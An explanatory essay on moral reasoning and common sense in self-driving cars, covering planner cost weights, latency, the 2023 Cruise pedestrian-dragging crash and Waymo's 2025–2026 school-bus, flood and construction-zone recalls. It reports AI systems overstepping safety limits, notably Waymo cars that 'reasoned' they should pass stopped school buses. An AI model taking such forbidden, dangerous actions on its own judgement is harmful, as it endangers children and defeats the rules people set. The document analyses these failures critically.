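# Moral reasoning in self-driving cars: what common sense it would take to go beyond programmed rules

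## What it would mean for a car to reason morally while driving

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a person at the controls. Engineers grade such systems from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the car industry. At level 2, the software handles steering and speed while a human driver keeps watch. At level 4, it does all the driving and must handle problems even if nobody responds to a request for help. A level 5 car could do this on any journey, but nobody sells one yet. The driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several American cities are level 4.

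Much of ordinary driving involves moral choices, though drivers seldom think of them that way. A driver decides how much room to leave a cyclist, and how slowly to pass a school gate when slowing down delays the traffic behind. In a self-driving car, engineers can make these decisions in advance, or the car could in principle make them as it drives. Deciding while driving is much harder, because it depends on how much of the street the software can interpret and how far the car travels before it reaches a decision.

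### From sensors to steering

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car and a van is parked at the kerb a little further on. Cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) measures shapes and distances, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. The perception stage turns these data into a description of the scene, including the cyclist's position and speed. The prediction stage estimates that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van but may stop behind it. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then compares trajectories, which are possible paths that specify the car's position at each moment over the next few seconds. The control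 stage turns the chosen trajectory into steering and braking. The process repeats a fraction of a second later with new sensor data, so the car carries out only the start of each plan.

Human choices enter this loop at several points, most plainly as written rules. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has a separate validation layer on board its cars. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and serves as a backstop if a path breaks one of them.

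Weights are harder to see. Many planners give each candidate trajectory a cost, which is a weighted sum of whatever the engineers want to avoid:

cost = (weight of risk × risk) + (weight of delay × delay)

Suppose that passing the cyclist at once carries 2 units of risk and no delay, that hanging back carries 0.5 units of risk and 8 seconds of delay, and that the car chooses the option with the lower score. Each second of delay adds one point. If the engineers weight a unit of risk at 4 points, passing scores 8 and hanging back scores 10, so the car passes. If they weight it at 6, passing scores 12 and hanging back scores 11, so the car hangs back. In choosing the weight, the engineers decide how many seconds of delay a cyclist's safety is worth, though no line of the program mentions it. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, note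 that two familiar families of moral theory can both be expressed in this kind of program. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would write a cost function, while a follower of Kant, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, would write constraints that no trajectory may violate.

The newsletter Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the cars of Waymo, Tesla and the British firm Wayve as all running on models that learn the whole task together, from sensor input to driving decision. Engineers who build such a model write fewer rules and choose more training examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company once relied heavily on recordings of good human drivers and now draws mostly on its own driverless miles. A second model, the "Critic",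 flags poor driving, and training in a simulator uses rewards and penalties, but people still had to decide what counts as poor driving.

### Rules, habits and reflection

Real-time ethical reflection means working out during the drive, from the situation at hand, which action is morally right. A pre-programmed rule is an instruction or weighting that people set before the drive and that the car applies without reconsidering it. A learned habit comes from training that ended before the drive, not from a rule that someone wrote. A car can leave cyclists plenty of room out of habit without weighing their safety against anything else.

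Gibea and Uszkai object that engineers who make cars imitate human drivers have no ethical framework to guide them. They would like cars to have "driving phronesis", after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, by which they mean the ability to make driving decisions that fit the context and draw on experience. On a familiar street, this may be no different from a very good habit. The difference would show in a situation unlike anything in the training data, where a car acting from habit could rely only on resemblance to what it had seen in training.

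A machine can also apply ethical rules in real time without reflecting on them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents software that holds a robot to social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while it operates, with negligible delay, in simulation and on a real machine. The rules are easy to change, but people have to change them. Rules can also encode common sense. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model Claude wrote about a hundred driving rules for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One slows the car in heavy rain, and another slows it when it cannot observe the cross traffic. These rules are sensible, but any reasoning that went into them was finished before the simulated car moved.

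Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that most work on machine ethics follows this pattern, and they want to change it. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hard ethics is the set of limits that law and safety requirements place on a system, and soft ethics covers the choices left open within those limits, where several actions may be defensible. Autili and colleagues want machines to make the soft choices during operation, by negotiating among the preferences of the people affected. Their paper is a research agenda, and its example is a drone that monitors the environment. This kind of negotiation suits a drone that has time to carry it out better than a car that must react immediately to a pedestrian.

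An older argument holds that fixed rules must eventually fail. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, argues that hard-wired ethics leaves a machine with no course of action in a situation nobody programmed it for. That seems too strong, because a rule such as "If in doubt, slow down and stop" gives the car something to do almost anywhere, although it can't guarantee that stopping is right. Philosophers also dispute whether rules can capture moral judgement at all.

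The philosopher James Moor drew a distinction in 2006 that helps to place all these machines. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), restates it with examples:

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and so does every car.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety in its design, like the device that warns pilots when the ground is near.
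- An explicit ethical agent picks out the morally relevant facts of a situation, applies general principles to them and finds a reasonable way out when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), as normal adult humans do.

A car with a validation layer is an implicit ethical agent, somewhat like a cockpit alarm. To reflect ethically in real time, the car would have to be an explicit one, which in Moor's terms acts *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. The learning agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) comes close to Moor's description of an explicit agent. Its default rules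 turn morally relevant facts into obligations, and a ranking determines which obligation gives way when the agent cannot meet them all. Starting with principles doesn't rule out reflection, since people also start with them. Whether the agent reflects depends on whether its verdict on a particular case was stored with the principles or had to be worked out from the facts.

A car could reason morally without being conscious. Moor points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and that what matters in ethics too is whether the machine gets the right information and processes it acceptably. One could test this by comparing the machine's decisions with people's, but people disagree about ethics, so Moor prefers to ask the machine for justifications and judge those. Driving models that write out their reasons make that test possible for cars, provided those reasons really produced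 the action. Moor also cautions that people might still rather keep a decision for themselves even if a machine is competent to make it.

### What common sense consists of

Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was probably that ethics depends heavily on common sense, and computers had very little of it. Common sense here means everyday knowledge of how things, people and customs work, and the ability to apply it to new situations. Applying it to new situations is the hard part. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach at the bottom of a wine glass. The robot should not pour the wine, but hardly any text mentions this, and few waiters ever need to know it. They call this the long tail, meaning that a few situations come up constantly and a vast number come up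 almost never. Their pessimism about the technology is out of date, since large language models now contain a great deal of everyday knowledge, but the long tail remains, and driving also has a long tail of rare situations.

Driving draws on several kinds of common sense, and a car may have one without the others.

Physical common sense concerns objects and forces. For example, a child who walks behind a parked van is still there when hidden from the camera, and will probably come out at the other end.

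Social common sense concerns what people intend, expect and are likely to do. Yu and colleagues give the common example of a ball rolling into the road. A driver who sees it expects a child to follow and slows down before any child appears.

A driver also needs to understand what a rule is meant to protect. Suppose a car is first in line at a red light and an ambulance comes up behind it. The light protects the cross traffic. If the junction is clear, edging a metre over the line and to one side endangers nobody, while staying put holds up the ambulance. Suryana and Rahmani (2025) observe in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* that automated vehicles often appear to prioritise following traffic rules strictly in everyday dilemmas like this, where human drivers may bend them.

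Much everyday knowledge takes the form of defaults with exceptions. For example, drivers typically stop at a red light, though irresponsible ones don't always. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*. They built a reasoning layer from such defaults and tested it in the CARLA simulator. The layer draws inferences from the behavior of other cars. If a group of cars crosses the junction from the side, it infers that the light facing the car is red, whatever the camera reports, because that many drivers are unlikely to all be breaking the law. If several cars change lanes at the same spot, far from any junction, it infers that something is probably lying in the road there. In the simulator, this caught the vision system's mistakes about traffic lights and obstacles. The inference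 can fail because the program counts two cars doing the same thing within 20 seconds as a group, and two drivers can change lanes for reasons other than an obstacle.

Finally, a driver has to notice when they don't understand something. Kimbrell and colleagues also address this, by running the reasoning layer only when the vision system's output is uncertain. The network assigns an amount of evidence to each possible answer. Each answer's probability is its share of the total evidence, and the uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by that total. With evidence of 40 for "red" and 10 for "not red", the probability of red is 80% and the uncertainty is 2/50, or 0.04. With 1.6 and 0.4, as might happen when glare half hides the light, the probability is still 80%, but the uncertainty is 2/2, or 1.

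This detects uncertainty about what an object is. It helps less when the software recognises every object but fails to understand the situation. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so the geometry of the scene gives the car no reason to keep away. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and language, to provide a signal to keep away, and the car can then turn around or take another route.

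### How far the car travels while it decides

All of this takes time, and time on the road is distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at a hard 8 m/s² it needs 13.9² / 16, or about 12 metres, to stop. That is before any thinking. Engineers call the time between receiving sensor data and producing a decision latency, and it adds to the distance directly:

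| Latency at 50 km/h | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 13.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 19.0 m |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 25.9 m |
| 3 s | 41.7 m | 53.7 m |

If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has just under 0.6 seconds before it must brake to stop in time. Software that reacts in a tenth of a second stops the car with more than six metres to spare, but if it deliberates for a full second before braking, the car hits the child at about 35 km/h. When a crash is less than a second away, a car can use only very fast methods, which today means rules and habits. Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and are also poor at spatial reasoning on their own, so a faster system drives the car and the language model sends it hints.

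When a car has several seconds to act, it can deliberate a little, so long as the fast loop keeps it safe meanwhile. A car that comes up behind a delivery van blocking its lane has time to consider whether the van is about to leave and whether an oncoming driver is making room. A car merging into dense traffic likewise has to judge from small changes in its neighbour's speed whether the neighbour will yield.

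At a closed road or an emergency scene, the car may have minutes to decide what to do. It can stay stopped while slower software interprets a police officer's hand signals, or it can call on remote assistance, where people in an operations centre answer its queries about situations it cannot resolve. The car covers no distance while it waits, but it may block a fire engine.

A car can also gain time for slower reasoning by slowing down early. At 30 km/h the braking distance is only 4.3 metres, so the same child at 20 metres leaves almost 1.9 seconds before the car must brake, more than three times as long as at 50. Some of the slow reasoning can also happen long before the drive. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that would not fit in a vehicle, then trains small, quick "student" models to reproduce their behaviour on the road without repeating whatever reasoning produced it.

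How much reflection a situation calls for depends on what the car has to understand, how long it has, and whether a rule written beforehand would be enough. With the ball in the road, the car had perhaps two seconds to understand that a ball in the street often has a child behind it, and the rule "slow down for balls" would have been enough. But that rule doesn't cover a runaway scooter or a dog trailing its lead. Engineers can keep adding to the list, or they can write "slow down for anything that moves into the road", but then the car will brake for plastic bags even with a lorry close behind it.

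## Cruise, October 2023: the car that pulled over with a person underneath

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The taxi ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was then Waymo's main rival.

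Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why this happened and released the findings, with many passages blacked out, in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car apparently did what its engineers had built it to do. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the published documents into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that a report Cruise paid for shows the company in the best possible light.

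### Eight seconds on 5th Street

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the kerbside lane, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Its lidar had detected the woman on the pavement 38 seconds before the impact, and the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. The woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

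| Seconds from the impact | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops, because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.55 metres short of the point where it will hit her | 30 km/h |
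| −0.25 | The software sends the command to brake | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 12 km/h |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in front of it. Its prediction model estimated that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived, and she was. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when approaching a pedestrian on a crossing, so the car may have broken a traffic rule here. Slowing down would also have left more time to react when she came back into the lane. A driver could have eased off without foreseeing a crash, just from knowing that people who step into traffic sometimes stop or turn round.

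About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, it compared each path with the Cruise car's own trajectory but did not check whether the Nissan might hit her. An onboard camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. The Cruise car kept its speed for about a second, then gently accelerated.

As the woman tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, the software recognised her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because the software detected "occupied space", meaning something unidentified in the lane. Cruise had programmed the car to treat such an object as a possible person. The precaution worked, but too late to reduce the car's speed by more than about 1 km/h.

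Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by sending the brake command the moment she landed. It sent the command half a second later. She landed about six and a half metres in front of the car, and a hard stop from 30 km/h takes a little over four metres. At that speed the car covers the difference in roughly a quarter of a second, and the brakes need part of that time to take effect. A human driver would not have stopped in time either, since even people who expect a hazard typically take more than a second to respond.

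The Cruise car had more time to stop earlier, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. According to Exponent's summary, the Cruise car's collision with her may have been unavoidable even if its software had reacted to that first impact, but this is hard to reconcile with the timings in the same report. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was 23 metres from where it ran her over, by a rough calculation from its speeds. Even after a one-second delay, it could have stopped in about 12 metres.

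### Why the car moved again

Cruise had written a separate routine for what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the routine either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on what the car had hit, which part of it had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed. The routine treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, so the software's failure to recognise the woman made no difference at this stage.

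The software located impacts using its tracking data from the instant before contact. By then the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car heads for the edge of the road.

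The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly. The software therefore didn't classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop, and the car pulled forward to find a better one. Koopman criticises the design as well as the error, arguing that a car that may have hit a person should not move off on its own, even after a side impact.

There was plenty of evidence that she was underneath. The left front wheel had run over her 0.23 seconds after first contact and set off the anti-lock brakes. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. As the car pulled forward, her body held it back and a front wheel spun. Eventually the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software registered a wheel malfunction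 and stopped the car. Otherwise, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 30 metres.

### What a driver would have known

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would have used ordinary physical common sense. A person who was in front of the car a moment ago and is now out of sight must still be somewhere, and after a bump under the front wheel, the most likely place is under the car.

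The driver would also have known that moving the car could injure her further. This case is unusual for a planner, which normally checks whether a trajectory would run into something. A person under the car isn't ahead of it, but any movement could hurt her.

Pulling over is usually a sound default after a crash, because it moves the car out of the way of oncoming traffic and clears the lane. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that SAE defines this only as a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. Cruise's cars had also drawn months of complaints for blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this influenced the design, though the published investigation doesn't confirm it. Pulling over protects people from a further collision, but in this case the manoeuvre itself endangered the woman.

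The decision to stay put required hardly any moral reflection. Anyone who knows that a woman is lying under the car knows not to drive off, and her injuries clearly matter more than a blocked lane. Better moral judgement would not have helped the car much without a better understanding of where she was. Even a machine with excellent judgement might still have pulled over if it had recorded only a side impact and an unsuitable stopping place.

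The car had only fractions of a second before the impact, but once it had stopped it could have waited. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the collision, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads, treated the car's movement after it had stopped as evidence that the cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved.

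### Whether one more rule would have been enough

This can be read as an ordinary engineering failure with ordinary remedies. If the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop. With a correct map, it might have stayed where it was. Training on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car or a rule against moving after hitting a person might also have worked.

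The recall supports this reading as far as this crash goes. Cruise updated the collision detection software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The company estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so they could easily have driven several times as far without encountering the problem.

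The other reading is that the next unforeseen case would have needed its own repair. Cruise had already made one such repair that year, after one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. The following month, Cruise recalled 300 units of software that could mispredict how articulated vehicles move, according to a notice from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023). That repair did not address what a car should do with a woman trapped underneath. In Carscoops' *AI Can't Think On Its Feet As Weird Situations Stump Self-Driving Cars*, Koopman complains that the machine learning approach is "reactive to things that went wrong".

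The wording of the recall that followed the crash points towards the second reading, though two recalls are a small sample and Waymo's later trouble with school buses and floodwater is better evidence on whether such fixes hold. The recall describes the defect as one that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Nothing in it suggests that Cruise gave the software a general ability to keep track of people who had disappeared from view, or to work out whom the car might hurt by moving. The car would need much the same understanding if a passenger's coat were caught in a door, and a better estimate of where a collision had occurred would not help.

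The recall also dealt only with what the cars did after a collision and did not change how they approached a crossing. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed that investigation, citing the recall and Cruise's having since gone out of business.

Engineers could write broader rules instead of one for every case. Cruise staff called that night's events an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into the next lane, and that the software needn't predict where the person will land. It could slow the car whenever a collision nearby looks likely and, after hitting someone, wait until a remote operator has confirmed that it is safe to move. Rules like these cover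 many situations that nobody has listed, but they also cause some needless braking and some blocked lanes.

A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 illustrates the second of these rules. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school. The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. Pulling over after hitting a person can be acceptable once somebody has established where the person is. A flat ban on moving would have left the car blocking the lane without helping the child.

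Even the rule about waiting has exceptions. A car that stops on a railway crossing may have to move before anyone has answered its call. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers draft guidance for the United Nations' rules on automated driving, lists a proposal to clarify that one requirement on behaviour after a collision allows an exception when the vehicle has to move before anyone can verify the state of its driving system. That exception is easy to write down, but to apply it on the railway crossing, the car would have to judge whether an approaching train was a greater danger than moving with someone possibly underneath.

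## Waymo, 2025–2026: stopped school buses and floodwater

Cruise's software had lost track of the woman under the car, but Waymo's cars have since failed even when their software had detected the hazard. Several stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its stop sign was still out. Another detected floodwater on the road ahead, slowed down and drove into it.

### Driving on past the bus

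When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross from behind the bus, where drivers can't see them.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, since Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

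Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for school buses and to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which included school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo notified the regulator of the defect, explains how the two instructions conflicted. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then, in Waymo's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

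People familiar with school buses know that a bus isn't about to leave while its stop arm is out. This small piece of social common sense removes the conflict, because drivers keep clear of buses to help them operate, and a bus needs to stand still while children are getting on or off. The car was stationary, so it had plenty of time to infer this.

To fix the problem, Waymo updated its software between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over clearing the way. The recall it filed in December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

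The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas had counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Cameras had recorded one car driving past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the streets at school times. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

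Waymo also said its cars had "proceeded cautiously" when nobody was in their path, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That defence misses the purpose of the law, which makes traffic wait even when the road looks empty because a child behind the bus may step out too late for anyone to react. A car that waits only until its own path is clear treats the bus like an ordinary pedestrian crossing.

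It is harder to say how well the November fix worked. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district that an update was in place, but they are weak evidence against the fix because all 19 occurred by 14 November and the update didn't reach every car until the 17th. Later violations are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had risen to 24 by mid-January, even though the district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in December.

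On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

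"Most" is difficult to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas the period after the fix includes most of a school year, during which Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. By a rough estimate, the fleet drove four times as far between the fix and the summer holidays as between the faulty release and the fix. Even if incidents per mile had fallen by three quarters, half of all incidents would still have happened after the fix. So the fix may have helped a lot, but it didn't end the violations.

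### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, heavy rain fell on San Antonio, Texas, and two flash flood warnings were in force, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for such water but not stop.

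Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle because it keeps the tyres in contact with the road, but a flood is dangerous at any speed. The underside of a car covers roughly eight square metres, so every 10 centimetres of water above the level of its floor pushes it upwards with a force equal to the weight of about 800 kilograms. A two-tonne car floats once the water is about 25 centimetres above its floor, which is around knee height. The tyres lose most of their grip before then, and after that the current carries the car. A driver also can't see how deep muddy water is or whether the road underneath has washed away, and so has to decide whether to cross before entering the water.

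The car's software had a label for the water but apparently no adequate connection from that label to the facts that the water may be deep, that deep water lifts a car, and that a floating car cannot steer or turn back. A child who has watched a toy float down a stream has most of the physical common sense needed to make these connections. People make them without being asked, but a planner makes them only if engineers wrote them or training produced them.

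A badly chosen number could have produced exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the planner turns back when

chance that the water is too deep × cost of driving into deep water > cost of a detour

and that the detour costs 10 points. If the engineers set the cost of driving into deep water at 10,000 points, because the car and anyone in it may be lost, the car turns back whenever the chance exceeds 0.1%. If they were thinking of a stalled motor and a tow truck and set it at 100 points, the car goes on until the chance exceeds 10%. Faced with a 5% chance, the first car turns round and the second drives in, although both have detected the same water.

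The San Antonio car wasn't short of time either. From 64 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s², a reasonable figure for a wet road, stops in about 32 metres, and this one had already slowed. It could then have waited indefinitely. Waymo doesn't explain in its filing why the fault was limited to faster roads. The software may have given too much weight to the danger of being hit from behind after stopping in a fast lane.

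A rule against entering water of unknown depth would have kept the car out of the creek. But storms leave water of unknown depth all over the roads, and a car that refused to enter any of it would be stuck until the streets dried. Someone still has to judge which water might be dangerous, and for now Waymo has given that job to people. On the day of the accident, it began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. The restrictions make an accident less likely, but they don't make a car any better at judging a flood it meets unexpectedly.

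### Missing common sense, or something duller

Igal Raichelgauz, chief executive of the driving software company Autobrains, told a Financial Times conference in May 2026 that "one of the biggest gaps in autonomous driving AI today is common sense," according to GMX's *Self-driving car boss confesses that autonomous vehicles lack 'common sense'*. He argued that a system trained on examples may need thousands or millions of them just to react to a traffic light, and that cars should also acquire knowledge through reasoning.

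Raichelgauz has a commercial interest in this view. The Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo credits him with pioneering "Thinking AI", which Autobrains offers as a way to handle rare situations. Waymo has an interest in the opposite view, and in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that nobody can press refresh on a moving car. His warning is a fair objection to solving the problem by putting a language model in charge.

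Two less interesting explanations for the recalls are that the cars saw badly or that engineers set the priorities wrongly. Waymo offered both for a third recall in 2026. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo's remedy addressed both faults and also made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in such a zone.

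Perception may have played a part with the buses as well. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo worked with the district to collect data on the buses' various light patterns, which suggests that the cars had not always recognised them. However, the fault Waymo described in December was in the cars' priorities. In San Antonio the car did detect the water, although it may have badly underestimated the depth.

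Waymo could separate these explanations by replaying the recorded scenes in a simulator and giving the planner correct information, such as that the stop arm is out or the water is 60 centimetres deep. If the simulated car stops, the original error was in perception; if it still drives on, the error is in how the planner uses correct information. Engineers could then adjust the weights and test the car on scenes that pose the same danger but look different, such as a school bus with broken lights and a teacher holding up a hand, or a flooded underpass where the only clue is the roof of an abandoned car. The test also needs harmless lookalikes, such as an empty bus in a depot with its stop arm out, or a wide puddle that other cars are crossing without trouble.

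If one adjustment fixed all of these, the original fault was probably a badly set threshold. Raichelgauz's argument would be much stronger if every scene needed its own repair, because the car would then be relying on a list of known dangers without understanding what makes them dangerous. NHTSA's new query may provide some evidence on this question. Later bus incidents with the same cause as the earlier ones would suggest a botched repair, while a different cause each time would look more like the long tail that Davis and Marcus described.

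The explanations overlap. An engineer who sets the penalty for entering a flood needs to know what floods do, so a bad threshold can mean that the engineer lacked common sense about floods. That gap is much easier to fill than one in the car, at least for situations that somebody has thought of.

In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Raichelgauz also calls on the industry to test for common sense during routine driving, before anything goes wrong. One of his examples is whether a car anticipates that a parked truck may hide pedestrians. Testing before accidents happen is sensible, but a car trained on thousands of parked trucks could pass this test by repeating a learned response, so unusual scenes would be a better test of common sense.

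Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues more broadly in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that a statistical estimate is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty, because the models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough to act on. Her example is a Cruise car that began a left turn in June 2022 and then stopped in the middle of the junction. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both.

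The San Antonio accident partly fits her argument. "Potentially untraversable" is an estimate, and the car lacked the judgement to treat it as reason enough to stop. But her claim that these systems cannot assess their own estimates is too strong. Kimbrell and colleagues' program measures its uncertainty, and Waymo's cars sometimes stop and ask a person to identify what is in front of them. These systems can detect their own uncertainty, but they don't always respond to it correctly.

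### A good record with strange gaps

The fleet that had these failures has a very good safety record overall. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) compared its crash rates over more than 220 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Newer figures on Waymo's safety website cover 271 million miles and imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark.

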